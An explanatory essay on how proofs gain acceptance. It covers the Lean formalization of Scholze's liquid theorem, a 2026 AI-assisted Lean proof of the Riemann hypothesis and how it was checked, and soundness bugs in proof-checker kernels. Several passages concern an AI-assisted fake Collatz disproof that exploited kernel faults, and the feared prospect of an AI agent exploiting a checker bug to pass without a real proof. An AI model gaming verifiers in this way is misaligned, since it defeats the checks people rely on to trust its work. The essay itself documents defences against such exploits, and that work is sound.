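Scholze found the proof during one week in July 2019, working almost entirely in his head, according to Quanta Magazine's *Proof Assistant Makes Jump to Big-League Math*. By Thursday only one piece was missing. Despite a hangover, he finished the proof on Friday because he doubted he could rebuild it in his head after the weekend. He did not write it down until November.

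In the challenge, Scholze wrote that the theorem was so important as a foundation that "being 99.9% sure is not enough". He expected others to cite it without reading the proof, so a mistake could go unnoticed. To his knowledge, every study group on condensed mathematics around the world had stopped short of this proof. He also worried that he could persuade people of a wrong proof. At school he had twice received full marks for wrong solutions in the selection exams for the mathematical olympiad, and later some top mathematicians had accepted his proof of a well-known conjecture in number theory before a fatal mistake turned up.

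Scholze's doubt was more specific than that of the Kepler referees, who had sampled a huge list of claims and could not say where a mistake might be, if there was one. Scholze knew which part worried him and could tell the formalizers when they had dealt with it. But a referee can hold up a paper by withholding approval, whereas nobody would have known of Scholze's doubt if he had kept quiet. Commelin feared spending two years on the check only for other mathematicians to reply, "we already knew this, Peter proved it". He therefore asked Scholze to vouch publicly for the importance of the work, which led to the challenge.

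Scholze's proof is therefore an awkward example of a rejected proof. Without the challenge, mathematicians might well have accepted the theorem on the strength of his name, and the danger would then have been accepting a false proof. Still, the proof had the features that make correct proofs hard to accept. Clausen told Nature in 2021 that "it looked convincing, but it was simply too novel". Commelin and Topaz argue that a journal would have struggled to referee it, because it mixes category theory, homological algebra, analysis and topology with combinatorics and convex geometry. They are probably right, though no journal had tried.

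### What Theorem 9.4 isolates

The part that worried Scholze is Theorem 9.4 in his lecture notes, of which the current version is Scholze (2026), in *Lectures on Analytic Geometry*. To get there, the proof first leaves the real numbers. School decimals show how. Write π as 3 + T + 4T² + T³ + 5T⁴ + …, with T standing for 1/10. The digits are whole numbers, and a bound on the size of such a series leaves only finitely many choices for each coefficient. Series of bounded size therefore form a profinite set, which the real numbers up to a given size do not. (The proof itself uses T = 1/2.)

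The theorem then concerns a chain of groups linked by maps, in which applying two maps in a row always gives zero. Such a chain is exact if anything a map d sends to zero comes from the previous group. Theorem 9.4 asserts a version of exactness with error bounds. If d(x) is small, then x is close to d(y) for some y in the previous group, with an error of at most k times the size of d(x). The groups consist of functions on series up to a certain size c, and c shrinks by a factor of k in passing from x to y. For each number of steps m along the chain, there are a k and a c₀ that work for every S, every V and every c ≥ c₀.

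The main trick is to split a series into N pieces of roughly equal size. Dividing each coefficient by N won't always work, because the coefficients must stay whole numbers. Suppose N = 2 and we measure size by setting T = 1/2 and adding the absolute values of the terms. The series 5T + 3T² has size 3.25, and it splits into 3T + T² and 2T + 2T², with sizes 1.75 and 1.5. In this simplest setting, the pieces never need to exceed an equal share by more than 1. That excess hardly matters once the series is large, which is why the theorem needs a c₀.

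Multiplying by T shrinks a series by a factor r′ and a vector in V by a factor r, where r is less than r′. A function in the chain therefore becomes smaller by r^b when we restrict it to series that are smaller by (r′)^b. The proof adds up N such functions, so the relevant bound is N·r^b. It also needs N to be at least k′/(r′)^b, where k′ is a constant chosen earlier, and N has to be a power of 2, which at most doubles it. This gives

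N·r^b ≤ 2k′(r/r′)^b.

Since r/r′ is less than 1, a large enough b makes the right-hand side as small as we like. But if k′ depended on b, it might grow faster than the other factor shrinks, and the argument would fail. The full proof has a hierarchy of such constants, and it works only if they are chosen in the right order. The induction proves a stronger statement, Theorem 9.5, which Scholze thought might be the most logically involved he had ever proved. He told Quanta Magazine that it was hard to know "which parts move by how much" when a parameter changes. A referee could find every line plausible and still miss a constant that depends on something it shouldn't.

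### From January to May 2021

On 20 January 2021, Commelin announced in *liquid tensor experiment* (Commelin, 2021), a thread on the Lean users' forum, that he, Adam Topaz and Buzzard had formalized the statement of Theorem 9.4. Scholze was impressed that this had taken about a month. He pointed out that volunteers would need little more than one lecture and its appendix, and could work on each lemma separately. Buzzard asked for a more detailed proof on paper. Commelin and Patrick Massot later edited and expanded Scholze's notes into *Blueprint for the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (Scholze, 2023). Its online version links the written steps to the Lean code and includes graphs of how the steps depend on one another.

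Commelin posted pieces of the proof on the forum, and people took those that suited them. Bhavik Mehta, a graduate student at Cambridge, spent a week on Gordan's lemma, a fact about whole-number solutions of inequalities that the splitting argument needs. Contributors did not have to understand the whole proof, and neither did Commelin, the project's leader, at the start. In *Breaking the one-mind-barrier*, he recalls that his attempts to understand the version on paper "all failed dramatically". Scholze had a similar problem while finding the proof, because he could not keep all its objects in his head at once. Lean kept track of the conditions attached to each lemma, so people could think about one step at a time.

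Commelin completed the Lean proof of Theorem 9.4 on 29 May. On 5 June Scholze wrote on Buzzard's blog that he had no remaining doubts about the main proof, though he guessed that the experiment was only about half finished. He had worried only about Theorem 9.4, which contained the delicate estimates. The other half used standard homological algebra, in which experts have long experience, but much of it did not yet exist in Lean. Quanta Magazine wrote prematurely that Lean had verified Scholze's work as "100% correct". Nature reported more carefully that the program had checked the heart of the proof.

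### The other half

The final theorem is about Ext groups of condensed abelian groups, so the team had to define these and prove their basic properties before stating it in Lean. According to an update in the Lean community's *Liquid Tensor Experiment*, the remaining work was to show that condensed abelian groups behave well enough for Ext groups to make sense, and then to build the usual tools for calculating with them.

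The team also had to connect the measures in the final theorem with the series in Theorem 9.4. Every real-valued measure comes from setting T = 1/2 in a measure whose values are series in T. Dividing out the multiples of 2 − T⁻¹, which is zero when T = 1/2, turns the series-valued measures into real-valued ones. The team then split off the part with no positive powers of T, which left exactly the space in Theorem 9.4. An expert might read these steps quickly on paper, but together with the missing algebra they took the team another year.

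The Lean community's *Completion of the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2022) reports that the project ended on 14 July 2022, during a workshop in Providence, Rhode Island. About a dozen mathematicians and several computer scientists had taken part. The final statement takes a few lines of Lean but depends on more than 1,000 definitions, so the team added files of examples to help outsiders check that the main definitions behave as expected.

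### What the work changed in the proof

The largest simplification was avoiding the hard proofs about Breen–Deligne resolutions. To calculate Ext groups, one usually replaces a complicated group with a chain of simpler ones, and Scholze's original proof used a Breen–Deligne resolution as that chain. Proving that the resolution exists takes technical results from homotopy theory, which nobody had formalized. By January 2021 Commelin had found a way to avoid the hard proofs in Theorem 9.4, and for the rest of the argument the team used an older, explicit construction by Saunders Mac Lane.

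Mac Lane's chain for a group A ends with formal symbols [a], one for every element a. The stage before has a symbol for every pair (a, b), and sends it to

[a + b] − [a] − [b].

Counting these differences as zero forces [a + b] to equal [a] + [b], which recovers the group A. The stage before that uses four elements arranged in a square and compares adding along rows with adding along columns. Further back, the chain contains material that a true resolution would not. This material doesn't change the lowest non-zero Ext group, so if all the Ext groups vanish for Mac Lane's chain, they vanish for A too. The team knew of no published source for this lemma. Scholze has since rewritten his notes to use Mac Lane's chain, and credits Commelin with the suggestion.

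The check also turned up two slips of the kind Scholze had feared, though neither endangered the theorem in the end. One concerned the size of an element in a quotient, where several elements count as the same. Its size is the greatest lower bound of the sizes of those elements, and none of them need attain it, just as 1, 1/2, 1/3, … has greatest lower bound 0 without containing 0. The proof needed an element whose size exceeded the bound by at most a small percentage. Such an element always exists if the bound is positive, but if the bound is zero, its size would have to be exactly zero, and there may be no such element. Scholze wrote in June 2021 that this had made him sweat a little for a day. His notes now include the repair, which moves to a smaller range of c, where a suitable element does exist. He also reported a faulty hypothesis in another proposition, which was quickly fixed.

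Scholze also learned why his proof works. When he posted the challenge, he could explain the move from real numbers to series only on technical grounds. In March 2021, while the team was formalizing the convex geometry, he realized that the move turns a non-convex problem about real numbers into a convex one about whole numbers. In his comparison, the places one can reach in an hour by car form something like a disc around the starting point, but they form scattered patches if one can also walk to a station, take a train to an airport and fly. He asked on the website MathOverflow whether analysts knew the method, and Terence Tao did not seem to. Scholze joked on Commelin's thread that this probably made a fatal mistake about ten times likelier, and Topaz replied that the chance would still be negligible.

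The experiment also settled a smaller question that Scholze had left open, which was how fast the constants k in Theorem 9.4 grow with m. The formalization in Lean required explicit constants, and the team verified that k grows doubly exponentially, roughly like 2 to the power 2ᵐ.

Scholze told Quanta Magazine that the experiment had "changed drastically" his impression of proof assistants, and that he now saw no obstacle in principle to formalizing anything in Lean. He was less sure that he would use one himself, and told Nature the same summer that he could not see how proof assistants would help his creative work. This is a little odd given what he had just learned about his own proof, though he learned it by working with the formalizers and not from the program's output.

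### Who accepted what

The formal proof removed a real doubt, but mainly one held by the theorem's own authors, and Scholze's doubt ended when Theorem 9.4 was formally verified, a year before the full theorem was. The full formal proof also does not cover everything people use in the liquid theory. The theory requires that liquid vector spaces stay liquid under the usual algebraic operations and have a well-behaved product. These facts follow from the vanishing of the Ext groups by a further argument on paper, which Scholze had described in the challenge as not completely obvious but very safe.

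There is less evidence that other mathematicians changed their behaviour. Clausen had sketched applications to complex geometry before the challenge. In summer 2022, around the time the team was finishing, he and Scholze taught a course that used the main theorem "as a black box" to prove classical results again, including Serre's theorem GAGA, which matches algebraic with analytic geometry on suitable complex spaces. The published version of the course cites Scholze's lecture notes for the main theorem's proof. Formalisation in Lean improved those notes, but they still contain an ordinary written proof.

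Other people have since built on the theory. *Liquid Tannaka Duality I* (2025) starts from liquid vector spaces, *Aspects of Condensed Mathematics* (2025) restates the main theorem in a longer treatment of the subject, and *Notes on Solid Geometry* (2026) treats their construction as established. This shows that the theorem is in use, but not that these authors would have hesitated without a formal proof. Commelin's fear that people would simply have trusted Scholze suggests that many of them would not have hesitated.

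Mathematicians also choose between theories for reasons unrelated to correctness. *Localising invariants in derived bornological geometry* (2025) compares its approach with the liquid one and with a newer variant that Clausen and Scholze call gaseous. It notes that an important class of spaces has a useful property, rigidity, in the gaseous theory but not in the liquid one.

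## How was a Lean-only proof of the Riemann hypothesis accepted within a day?

Unlike Scholze and Clausen's theorem, the Riemann hypothesis had no written proof that people could read if they doubted the Lean version. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, worked out the proof with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean, along with a four-page note. The people who maintain Lean and Mathlib certified it the next day.

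### What the hypothesis asserts

Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The sum converges when the real part of s is greater than 1, and the function extends smoothly in exactly one way to every other complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. It has infinitely many other zeros, and the hypothesis is that they all have real part 1/2.

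The zeros control how far the prime numbers stray from their average spacing. A standard formula, the logarithmic integral, estimates the number of primes up to x. There are 37,607,912,018 primes up to a trillion, and the formula overshoots by 38,263. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error at that size cannot exceed about 1.1 million, and in general the error grows at most a little faster than the square root of x. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that thousands of published results assume the hypothesis. Alpöge's release also covers the same statement for Dirichlet L-functions, whose zeros control how the primes are distributed in sequences such as 7, 17, 27, 37, …

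### Reasons to disbelieve it

People claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis every year, and almost all of them are wrong. Michael Atiyah, a Fields medallist, presented a proof in 2018 that did not convince his colleagues. "Nobody believes any proof of the Riemann hypothesis because it is so difficult," he said, according to Popular Science's *A British mathematician thinks he’s cracked a secret worth a million bucks*.

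Alpöge's note would not have persuaded many people. It describes the argument only in fragments. The method derives from one that Stepanov used for a simpler version of the problem, and Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea for extending it to the whole numbers. He says he has not mastered large parts of the proof. An expert told Quanta Magazine, in *Transformation* (2026), that the note "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously. The timing also looked odd because Anthropic had gone public the day before.

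The code was also hard to read. Volunteers who unpacked the archive found 175,187 files with around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and no comments. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. It is nearly seven times the size of Mathlib.

### Four questions

Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard had posted a procedure for judging such code on his blog, Xena. Does the Lean statement match the theorem in ordinary mathematical language? Does the code compile? Does it prove that statement? And does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel? Andrew Sutherland of MIT began publishing answers on the day of the release. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, had these results by 22:05 UTC that evening:

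| Check | Finished (UTC) | What a pass rules out |
|---|---|---|
| All 175,187 modules compile | 16:43 | Missing files and steps that Lean cannot complete |
| The main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms | no time given | A gap left as `sorry`, or an extra assumption |
| The Mathlib files match the official ones byte for byte | no time given | A doctored library |
| Lean's own checker replays every module | about 18:17 | A step that got past the kernel during compilation |
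| nanoda, a separate kernel written in Rust, accepts the exported proof | 19:05 | A fault found only in Lean's kernel |
| con-leche, another separate kernel, accepts the exported proof | 21:19 | A fault that Lean's kernel and nanoda share |
| con-leche matches the theorems with an outside copy of their statements | 21:19 | A changed statement or definition |
| lean4lean, a fourth kernel, accepts every module | about 21:55 | A fault that the other three share |

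Only people can judge whether the formal statement matches the Riemann hypothesis, and here they had done most of that work in advance. Alpöge's final theorem uses the definition of the hypothesis that was already in Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes a project to add these functions to the library, which included a formal statement of the hypothesis. The paper came out sixteen months before the proof was released, so nobody could have shaped the definition to suit this proof. The definition is one line long, though it relies on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, and members of the community read the definitions again by hand.

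There is also a check that doesn't require reading anything about the zeta function. In 1984 Guy Robin showed that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to an inequality about the divisors of whole numbers. For every n above 5,040, it says,

the sum of the divisors of n < 1.781… × n × log log n,

where the logarithms are natural. At 5,040 itself the divisors add up to 19,344 and the right-hand side is about 19,237, so the inequality fails. At 10,080 they add up to 39,312 and the right-hand side is about 39,877, so it holds. Somebody had already formalized the step from the Riemann hypothesis to Robin's inequality, and volunteers joined that work to Alpöge's proof, as Maier reports. If Mathlib's definition had been accidentally too weak, the step should not have gone through. The formal statement is therefore at least as strong as the real hypothesis, provided that the much simpler statement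 about divisors is right.

**Does the code compile?** Sutherland compiled all of it without errors, and Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon University compiled it after him. By the next day dozens of people had compiled it and obtained the same exported proof. One group did so in a sandbox with no access to the network or the rest of the machine, a sensible precaution with AI-written code because compiling a Lean file can run programs. Together, these builds rule out that the proof works only on its author's computer or fetches something from elsewhere.

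Compiling is a weak test by itself, because Lean compiles a file that contains `sorry` and only gives a warning. So Sutherland also listed the axioms behind each of the five main theorems.

**Does it prove that statement?** This may seem to repeat Buzzard's opening question, but a file can display the right words and mean something else by them. Suppose that a file does not load Mathlib's definition and contains these two lines:

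```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop := True
theorem riemannHypothesis : RiemannHypothesis := trivial
```

The first line defines the "Riemann hypothesis" as a statement that is true by definition, and the second proves it. The file compiles and uses no axioms. Anyone would notice this in a two-line file, but in 175,187 files the false definition could be anywhere.

A program called Comparator checks for this. Someone other than the author writes a "challenge", a short file that imports only Mathlib and states the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof. Comparator tests whether the submitted theorem has the same statement, including every definition it depends on, and whether it uses only permitted axioms. It then passes the proof to one or more kernels. The program's documentation on Reservoir, a website for Lean packages, lists what a user still has to assume, including that the sandbox is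 secure and that a kernel is correct. The Lean Zulip Chat Archive shows that members of the Lean community were recommending such challenge files months before the release.

Here the challenge and everything it depends on contain 51,692 definitions, theorems and other declarations, compared with 1,468,418 in the full proof. A reader who wants to know what Alpöge proved can therefore ignore more than 96% of the material, and most of the rest is groundwork from Mathlib. The proof passed Comparator's statement test and con-leche's separate version of it.

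After the bogus disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July, it was reasonable to worry that the proof exploited a bug in the kernel. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Joachim Breitner, who created con-leche, recalls that some people feared an AI agent might find it easier to exploit such a bug than to write the proof it was asked for. He says he has never seen an agent try this unless somebody told it to.

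The remedy, which Pollack proposed, is to give the full derivation to separate checkers. They receive it as plain data, which cannot execute code. Con-leche and a sister program, con-ron, also come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem if set theory is consistent.

No checker rejected the proof, though a hostile reader could have reported a few of the runs as failures. The copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with the latest version of Lean gave no verdict, because they did not support one kind of definition in the proof. A newer copy of con-leche accepted it. The program lean4lean hit its step limit in five modules and passed them once Sutherland raised the limit.

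### The certificate

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) appeared at 13:55 UTC on 21 November, about 21 hours after Sutherland's compilation finished. It goes through each of Buzzard's questions and states "full confidence" that the proof is correct. It certifies only the Riemann hypothesis itself, although con-leche had matched all five theorems, including the one for Dirichlet L-functions.

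The certificate includes Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof, but Maier lists that run as unfinished on the morning of 22 November. The kernel stages of the official Comparator run, which Buzzard had said he was waiting for, were also unfinished. The certificate's discrepancy matters little, because the official kernel had already replayed the same proof module by module, and faster programs had accepted the export.

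Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so the AI system that helped write the proof also helped test it. That would be a serious problem if readers had to take his word for the result, but he put the exported proof online with instructions, and anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat the test. Con-leche needs half that much memory and took under four minutes on a large machine.

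People could check the proof within a day because most of what they needed already existed. Mathlib contained the statement of the hypothesis. Comparator was already the usual tool for checking such claims, and in August Anthropic had used it on an earlier result about the zeta function, which Claude had found while failing to prove the hypothesis. Con-leche had been part of Lean for about five weeks (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). People could still have checked the proof in the spring, but probably not overnight, and they would have had fewer safeguards against a faulty kernel.

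### Clay and the journals

Mathematicians soon began to speak of the hypothesis as proved. On 1 December, hundreds of them gathered in a lecture theatre in Cambridge to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes the problem as solved.

Official recognition is slower. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prize Problems, so the institute offers a million dollars for a proof. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) calls the announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance" and accepts that the proof has passed formal verification, but does not award the prize. The institute says that its rules concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding", and that it sees value in an unhurried evaluation. It expresses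 no doubt about the theorem, but it is asking for acceptance based on understanding, which no proof assistant provides.

Journals have no paper to referee yet. *AI-assisted proof of Riemann Hypothesis passes independent verification* (2026), which appeared in the journal The Innovation Insights three days after the release, is a two-page news item about the checking. Alpöge plans to write the argument up properly and expects it to become much shorter.

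### The same argument on paper

Alpöge also had a prose version of more than 250,000 pages, drafted with Claude, but he chose not to publish it. Suppose he had published it and there had been no Lean code.

A referee who read twenty pages every working day would need about fifty years to finish the manuscript. Twelve referees had exhausted themselves on the written proof of the Kepler conjecture, which was about 300 pages long. An editor could in theory divide the manuscript among a thousand mathematicians, with 250 pages each, but the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past half-century, and somebody would still have to check that the pieces fit together. The referees also could not have sent the author many questions. The draft seems to have been tedious to read, since its first theorem began with the observation that a real number other than 1/2 is either greater or less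 than 1/2.

If the proof had not been in Lean, almost certainly nobody would have tried to check it. Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that checking an important proof usually takes months, even when experts have decided to read it. Nearly every claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis is wrong, so it is sensible to refuse to read a quarter of a million pages in support of another. In this case, refusing would have meant rejecting a correct proof, and the rejection would have lasted unless a shorter or formal proof came along later. This seems to be the clearest case so far of a proof that people accepted only because it was in Lean.

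AI systems could have read the manuscript, and a case from the same day suggests how that might have gone. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft, written without AI, in which Alessandro Masullo claims to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Vakil had planned to release it a year later, and another Stanford mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading it for months. About eight hours after the posting, Vakil added that several people had reported problems "identified with the assistance of different AI models" (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Masullo himself says his draft is far from ready.

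By the end of the day, Masullo's human proof had no verdict, though it was less than 1/250th as long as Alpöge's prose draft, while the Lean proof was most of the way to one. It would be unfair to treat this as a contest, because Masullo's draft came out early and he may yet repair the problem in it. The Lean proof has established his conclusion for the zeta function at least, but this is no evidence that his argument works.

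The episode also shows a limit of AI readers. They can find mistakes quickly, but when they find none, an editor still doesn't know whether the proof is correct. A draft of 250,000 pages would surely contain slips, even if the underlying argument was sound. AI readers would have reported some within hours, and many mathematicians would reasonably have stopped there.

### 722 papers in one day

OpenAI's release of 6 October shows what happens when the same tools meet many theorems at once. The company had given an internal model about 4,000 open problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Published figures for the output look inconsistent, mostly because they count different things:

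| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 722 | Manuscripts |
| 372 | Problems on which the manuscripts report progress |
| 377 | "Results", in Quanta Magazine's count |
| about 325 | Manuscripts with some Lean code (45% of 722) |
| 290 | Theorems with Lean code |
| about 252 | Theorems whose Lean code states the paper's main result |

OpenAI sorted the manuscripts into 372 groups, so each problem has nearly two manuscripts on average. A problem can also have more than one result, which may explain the five extra in Quanta's count, though Quanta does not say so. Several manuscripts may share the Lean code for one theorem, which would explain the gap between Buzzard's figures of 325 and 290. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) uses a stricter measure and finds that 42% have a complete Lean certificate, which is about 156 if the percentage refers to problems.

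Buzzard got his last figure by subtracting about 38 theorems for which the Lean code does not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had supplied whatever code it had and never claimed that the code proved every main result, but a hurried reader could easily take "comes with Lean code" to mean that it did.

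OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts in less than a day, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. The cause was a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. By 10 October the company had repaired fourteen others. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal for research at this level.

Papers with Lean code are probably safer, since a kernel would reject a step that depended on a wrong sign, but the withdrawals are poor evidence for this. About 55% of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so three independent errors striking at random would all fall in that group about one time in six. But a single sign error caused all three withdrawals, so the chance was about one in two.

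By mid-November nobody had systematically tested the October papers against Buzzard's questions. He expected the papers to pass and knew of nothing to stop people from trying. Dozens of people volunteered for the Riemann hypothesis, which was a single theorem with its statement already in Mathlib. For the October release, somebody needs to compare about 290 formal statements with their accompanying papers, in fields from geometry to computer science, and few of those theorems are famous enough to attract that many volunteers.

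## Can the proof checker itself be wrong?

Every check of the Riemann hypothesis proof depended on a program, and programs have bugs. A bug that lets a proof checker accept an invalid proof is called a soundness fault. Lean's developers repaired several soundness faults between July and September 2026, most of which people had found with help from AI systems.

### Why one false proof is enough

A soundness fault can affect more than the theorem where it is found, because any statement can be proved from a contradiction. Suppose a checker has accepted both P and "not P", and let Q be any other statement, such as the Riemann hypothesis or its negation. Since P holds, "P or Q" holds too. But "not P" rules out P, so Q must hold.

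Lean has a statement called `False`, which should have no proof, and a rule that derives anything from it:

```
theorem rh (h : False) : RiemannHypothesis := h.elim
```

This line compiles without relying on a bug. It is harmless because it proves the Riemann hypothesis only if given `h`, a proof of `False`, but a soundness bug in the checker can make such a proof possible.

A fault in the kernel does not, however, invalidate proofs that don't rely on the fault, and once the developers have repaired the kernel, anyone can use it to recheck old proofs. The kernel in Lean 4.35.0, which includes the summer's repairs, accepts all of Mathlib after about 34 minutes of processor time, according to the Lean Kernel Arena, a website that tests Lean checkers. Mathlib's theorems therefore did not depend on the repaired faults.

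### The usual defence

A small kernel limits the harm from bugs elsewhere in the system, and exporting a proof as plain data keeps hostile code away from the checker. Exporting was enough to avoid a fault that Patrick Hulin found using the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) explains that hostile code could exploit the fault only if it ran in the same process as the kernel, so the fault did not affect anyone who used Comparator as recommended.

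A different fault might remain after the export, so people also run checkers by other programmers, such as Chris Bailey's nanoda and Mario Carneiro's lean4lean. Mark Adams had earlier applied the same idea when he replayed part of the Kepler proof in HOL Zero.

According to *Lean4Lean* (2024), Lean's designers had seen periodic news of unsoundness in Coq (now Rocq), whose kernel had many interacting features, so they chose simpler foundations and encouraged external checkers. Nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its entire release history, and for years these precautions seemed more than enough. In hindsight that record is less reassuring, because it also depended on how hard people had looked.

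### The summer of 2026

The Collatz conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and multiplying it by three and adding one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and a copy of nanoda accepted it.

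Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a small proof of `False`. This showed that the "disproof" had nothing to do with the Collatz conjecture, which remains open. According to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report and released a corrected version the same day. De Moura, who created Lean, attributes the fault to a mistake in the program, not a flaw in Lean's logic. Exporting the proof did not help this time. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warned that the fault could be exploited even against users of Comparator.

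Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then searched the kernel for more faults, first with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity and then with other internal models. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) lists three more ways to prove `False`, all of which he reported.

| Made public in 2026 | Found by | What stops a false proof that uses the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Exporting the proof |
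| 28 July | Kumar, with AI assistance | An up-to-date nanoda |
| 1 August (several faults) | Selsam, with a cybersecurity AI | nanoda |
| 14 September | Selsam, with OpenAI's models | nanoda |
| 14 September | Selsam, with OpenAI's models | Probably lean4lean, but not nanoda, which had the same fault |
| 14 September | Selsam, with OpenAI's models | Any checker that does not run on Lean's runtime |

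Breitner mentions a spike of bugs in other proof assistants besides Lean, and people working with Claude found seven kernel bugs in Rocq. He attributes the spike to AI models that had become very good at finding bugs. The bugs may have been there for some time.

### Does a second checker make an error a thousand times rarer?

Suppose that each of two checkers errs by chance on one proof in a thousand. If their errors have nothing to do with each other, both err on the same proof with probability

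1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

The second factor should be the chance that the second checker errs on a proof the first has wrongly accepted. That chance is higher than one in a thousand if the programs share faults, and some do. Lean4lean had the Collatz fault because its handling of the relevant definitions was ported from the official kernel. Nanoda shared one of the three faults in the September list. If one fault in ten is common to both programs, both err on about one proof in 10,000. That is a tenth of the error rate of one checker, but a hundred times the rate given by the simple product.

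The Lean Kernel Arena allows a rough test of whether different checkers make the same mistakes. By early December it listed 36 checkers, written in languages that include COBOL, Fortran and TeX, and it runs them all on 97 invalid proofs. Twenty-seven checkers accept none of the proofs, though a few of those 27 decline many of the tests. The other nine accept between one and six each. Among these nine, lazylean accepts three, and nanoclo and vow-lean-kernel accept two each. If those mistakes fell at random among the 97 proofs, the chance that all three programs would accept the same one would be about one in 800. Yet all three do accept the same proof, and so do three other checkers, although some of the six are versions of one another. This overlap is not very surprising, because cases that are subtle for one programmer are subtle for others too.

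The calculation also fails in the July case, but for a different reason. The official kernel and nanoda had unrelated faults in different parts of the checking, so a proof picked at random would almost never have triggered both, but Kumar's proof had just the form needed to do so. The risk from proofs like that depends on whether any proof can get past every checker and whether somebody can find it, and hardly at all on how rare the errors are.

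The timing was also odd, because Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda fault, and Bailey's program had been repaired, a week before Gopinathan's report on Lean. Kumar thinks this was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Breitner guessed that models strong enough to find the Lean fault had only just become available.

Paulson drew a harsh conclusion from the episode. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that got through a proof assistant's kernel, and nanoda had now failed as well. He compared stored proofs to a spare car that you tow everywhere on a trailer. When your car breaks down under the load, the spare doesn't start either. Paulson prefers a design that Robin Milner introduced about half a century ago, in which a theorem is a protected kind of data that only the kernel's own functions can create. A program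 built this way has no need to store the whole derivation. (Paulson did not claim that this makes a system immune, and pointed out that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too.)

De Moura replied, in effect, that the second checker had done its job, because the false proof needed two distinct bugs and worked only against a week-old copy of nanoda. His account also describes the first batch of faults Selsam found. Nanoda catches all of them, so a false theorem built on them would have failed at the second checker. These are not quite the cases Paulson asked for, since Selsam was hunting for faults and nobody had been about to believe a false theorem. Still, De Moura's argument seems the stronger one, provided that people keep both programs up to date, because each extra checker means that a cheat must find another fault that is unfixed at the same time.

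### Checkers with a proof of their own

A better answer is a checker that has been proved unable to accept a false statement. Carneiro had been working towards one for years with lean4lean, but in July his proof did not yet cover the kind of definition behind the Collatz fault. De Moura thinks finishing that part would have exposed the fault.

Breitner first tried something less ambitious, a checker that would justify each of its steps while it ran. Write [e] for the set that stands for a Lean expression e. Whenever the program simplified e to e′, it would also prove, in a simple system of set theory, that

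[e] = [e′],

and whenever it found that e had type t, it would prove that [e] is a member of [t]. Such a program certifies one Lean proof at a time. It could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use, and he gave it up after a few weeks.

Con-leche, which he developed next, moves that work into a single proof about the program. De Moura explains that the proof shows everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. In the model, each statement becomes a set and each proof of it becomes a member of that set. `False` becomes the empty set, so if con-leche accepted a proof of `False`, the empty set would have a member, which is impossible. The argument covers every possible input, including one designed to deceive the program, so it does not depend on how likely an error is. It also addresses the worry that Lean's logic might be faulty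 even where the program follows it correctly.

Claude wrote both con-leche and its correctness proof, under Breitner's close supervision. The assurance that con-leche is correct comes from the proof, which Lean's official kernel has checked. This is partly circular, because faults in the official kernel prompted the work. The circularity would matter only if the correctness proof contained an error that the kernel missed because of a remaining fault. The Arena uses the con-leche project as one of its tests, and most of the 36 checkers, including nanoda, accept it.

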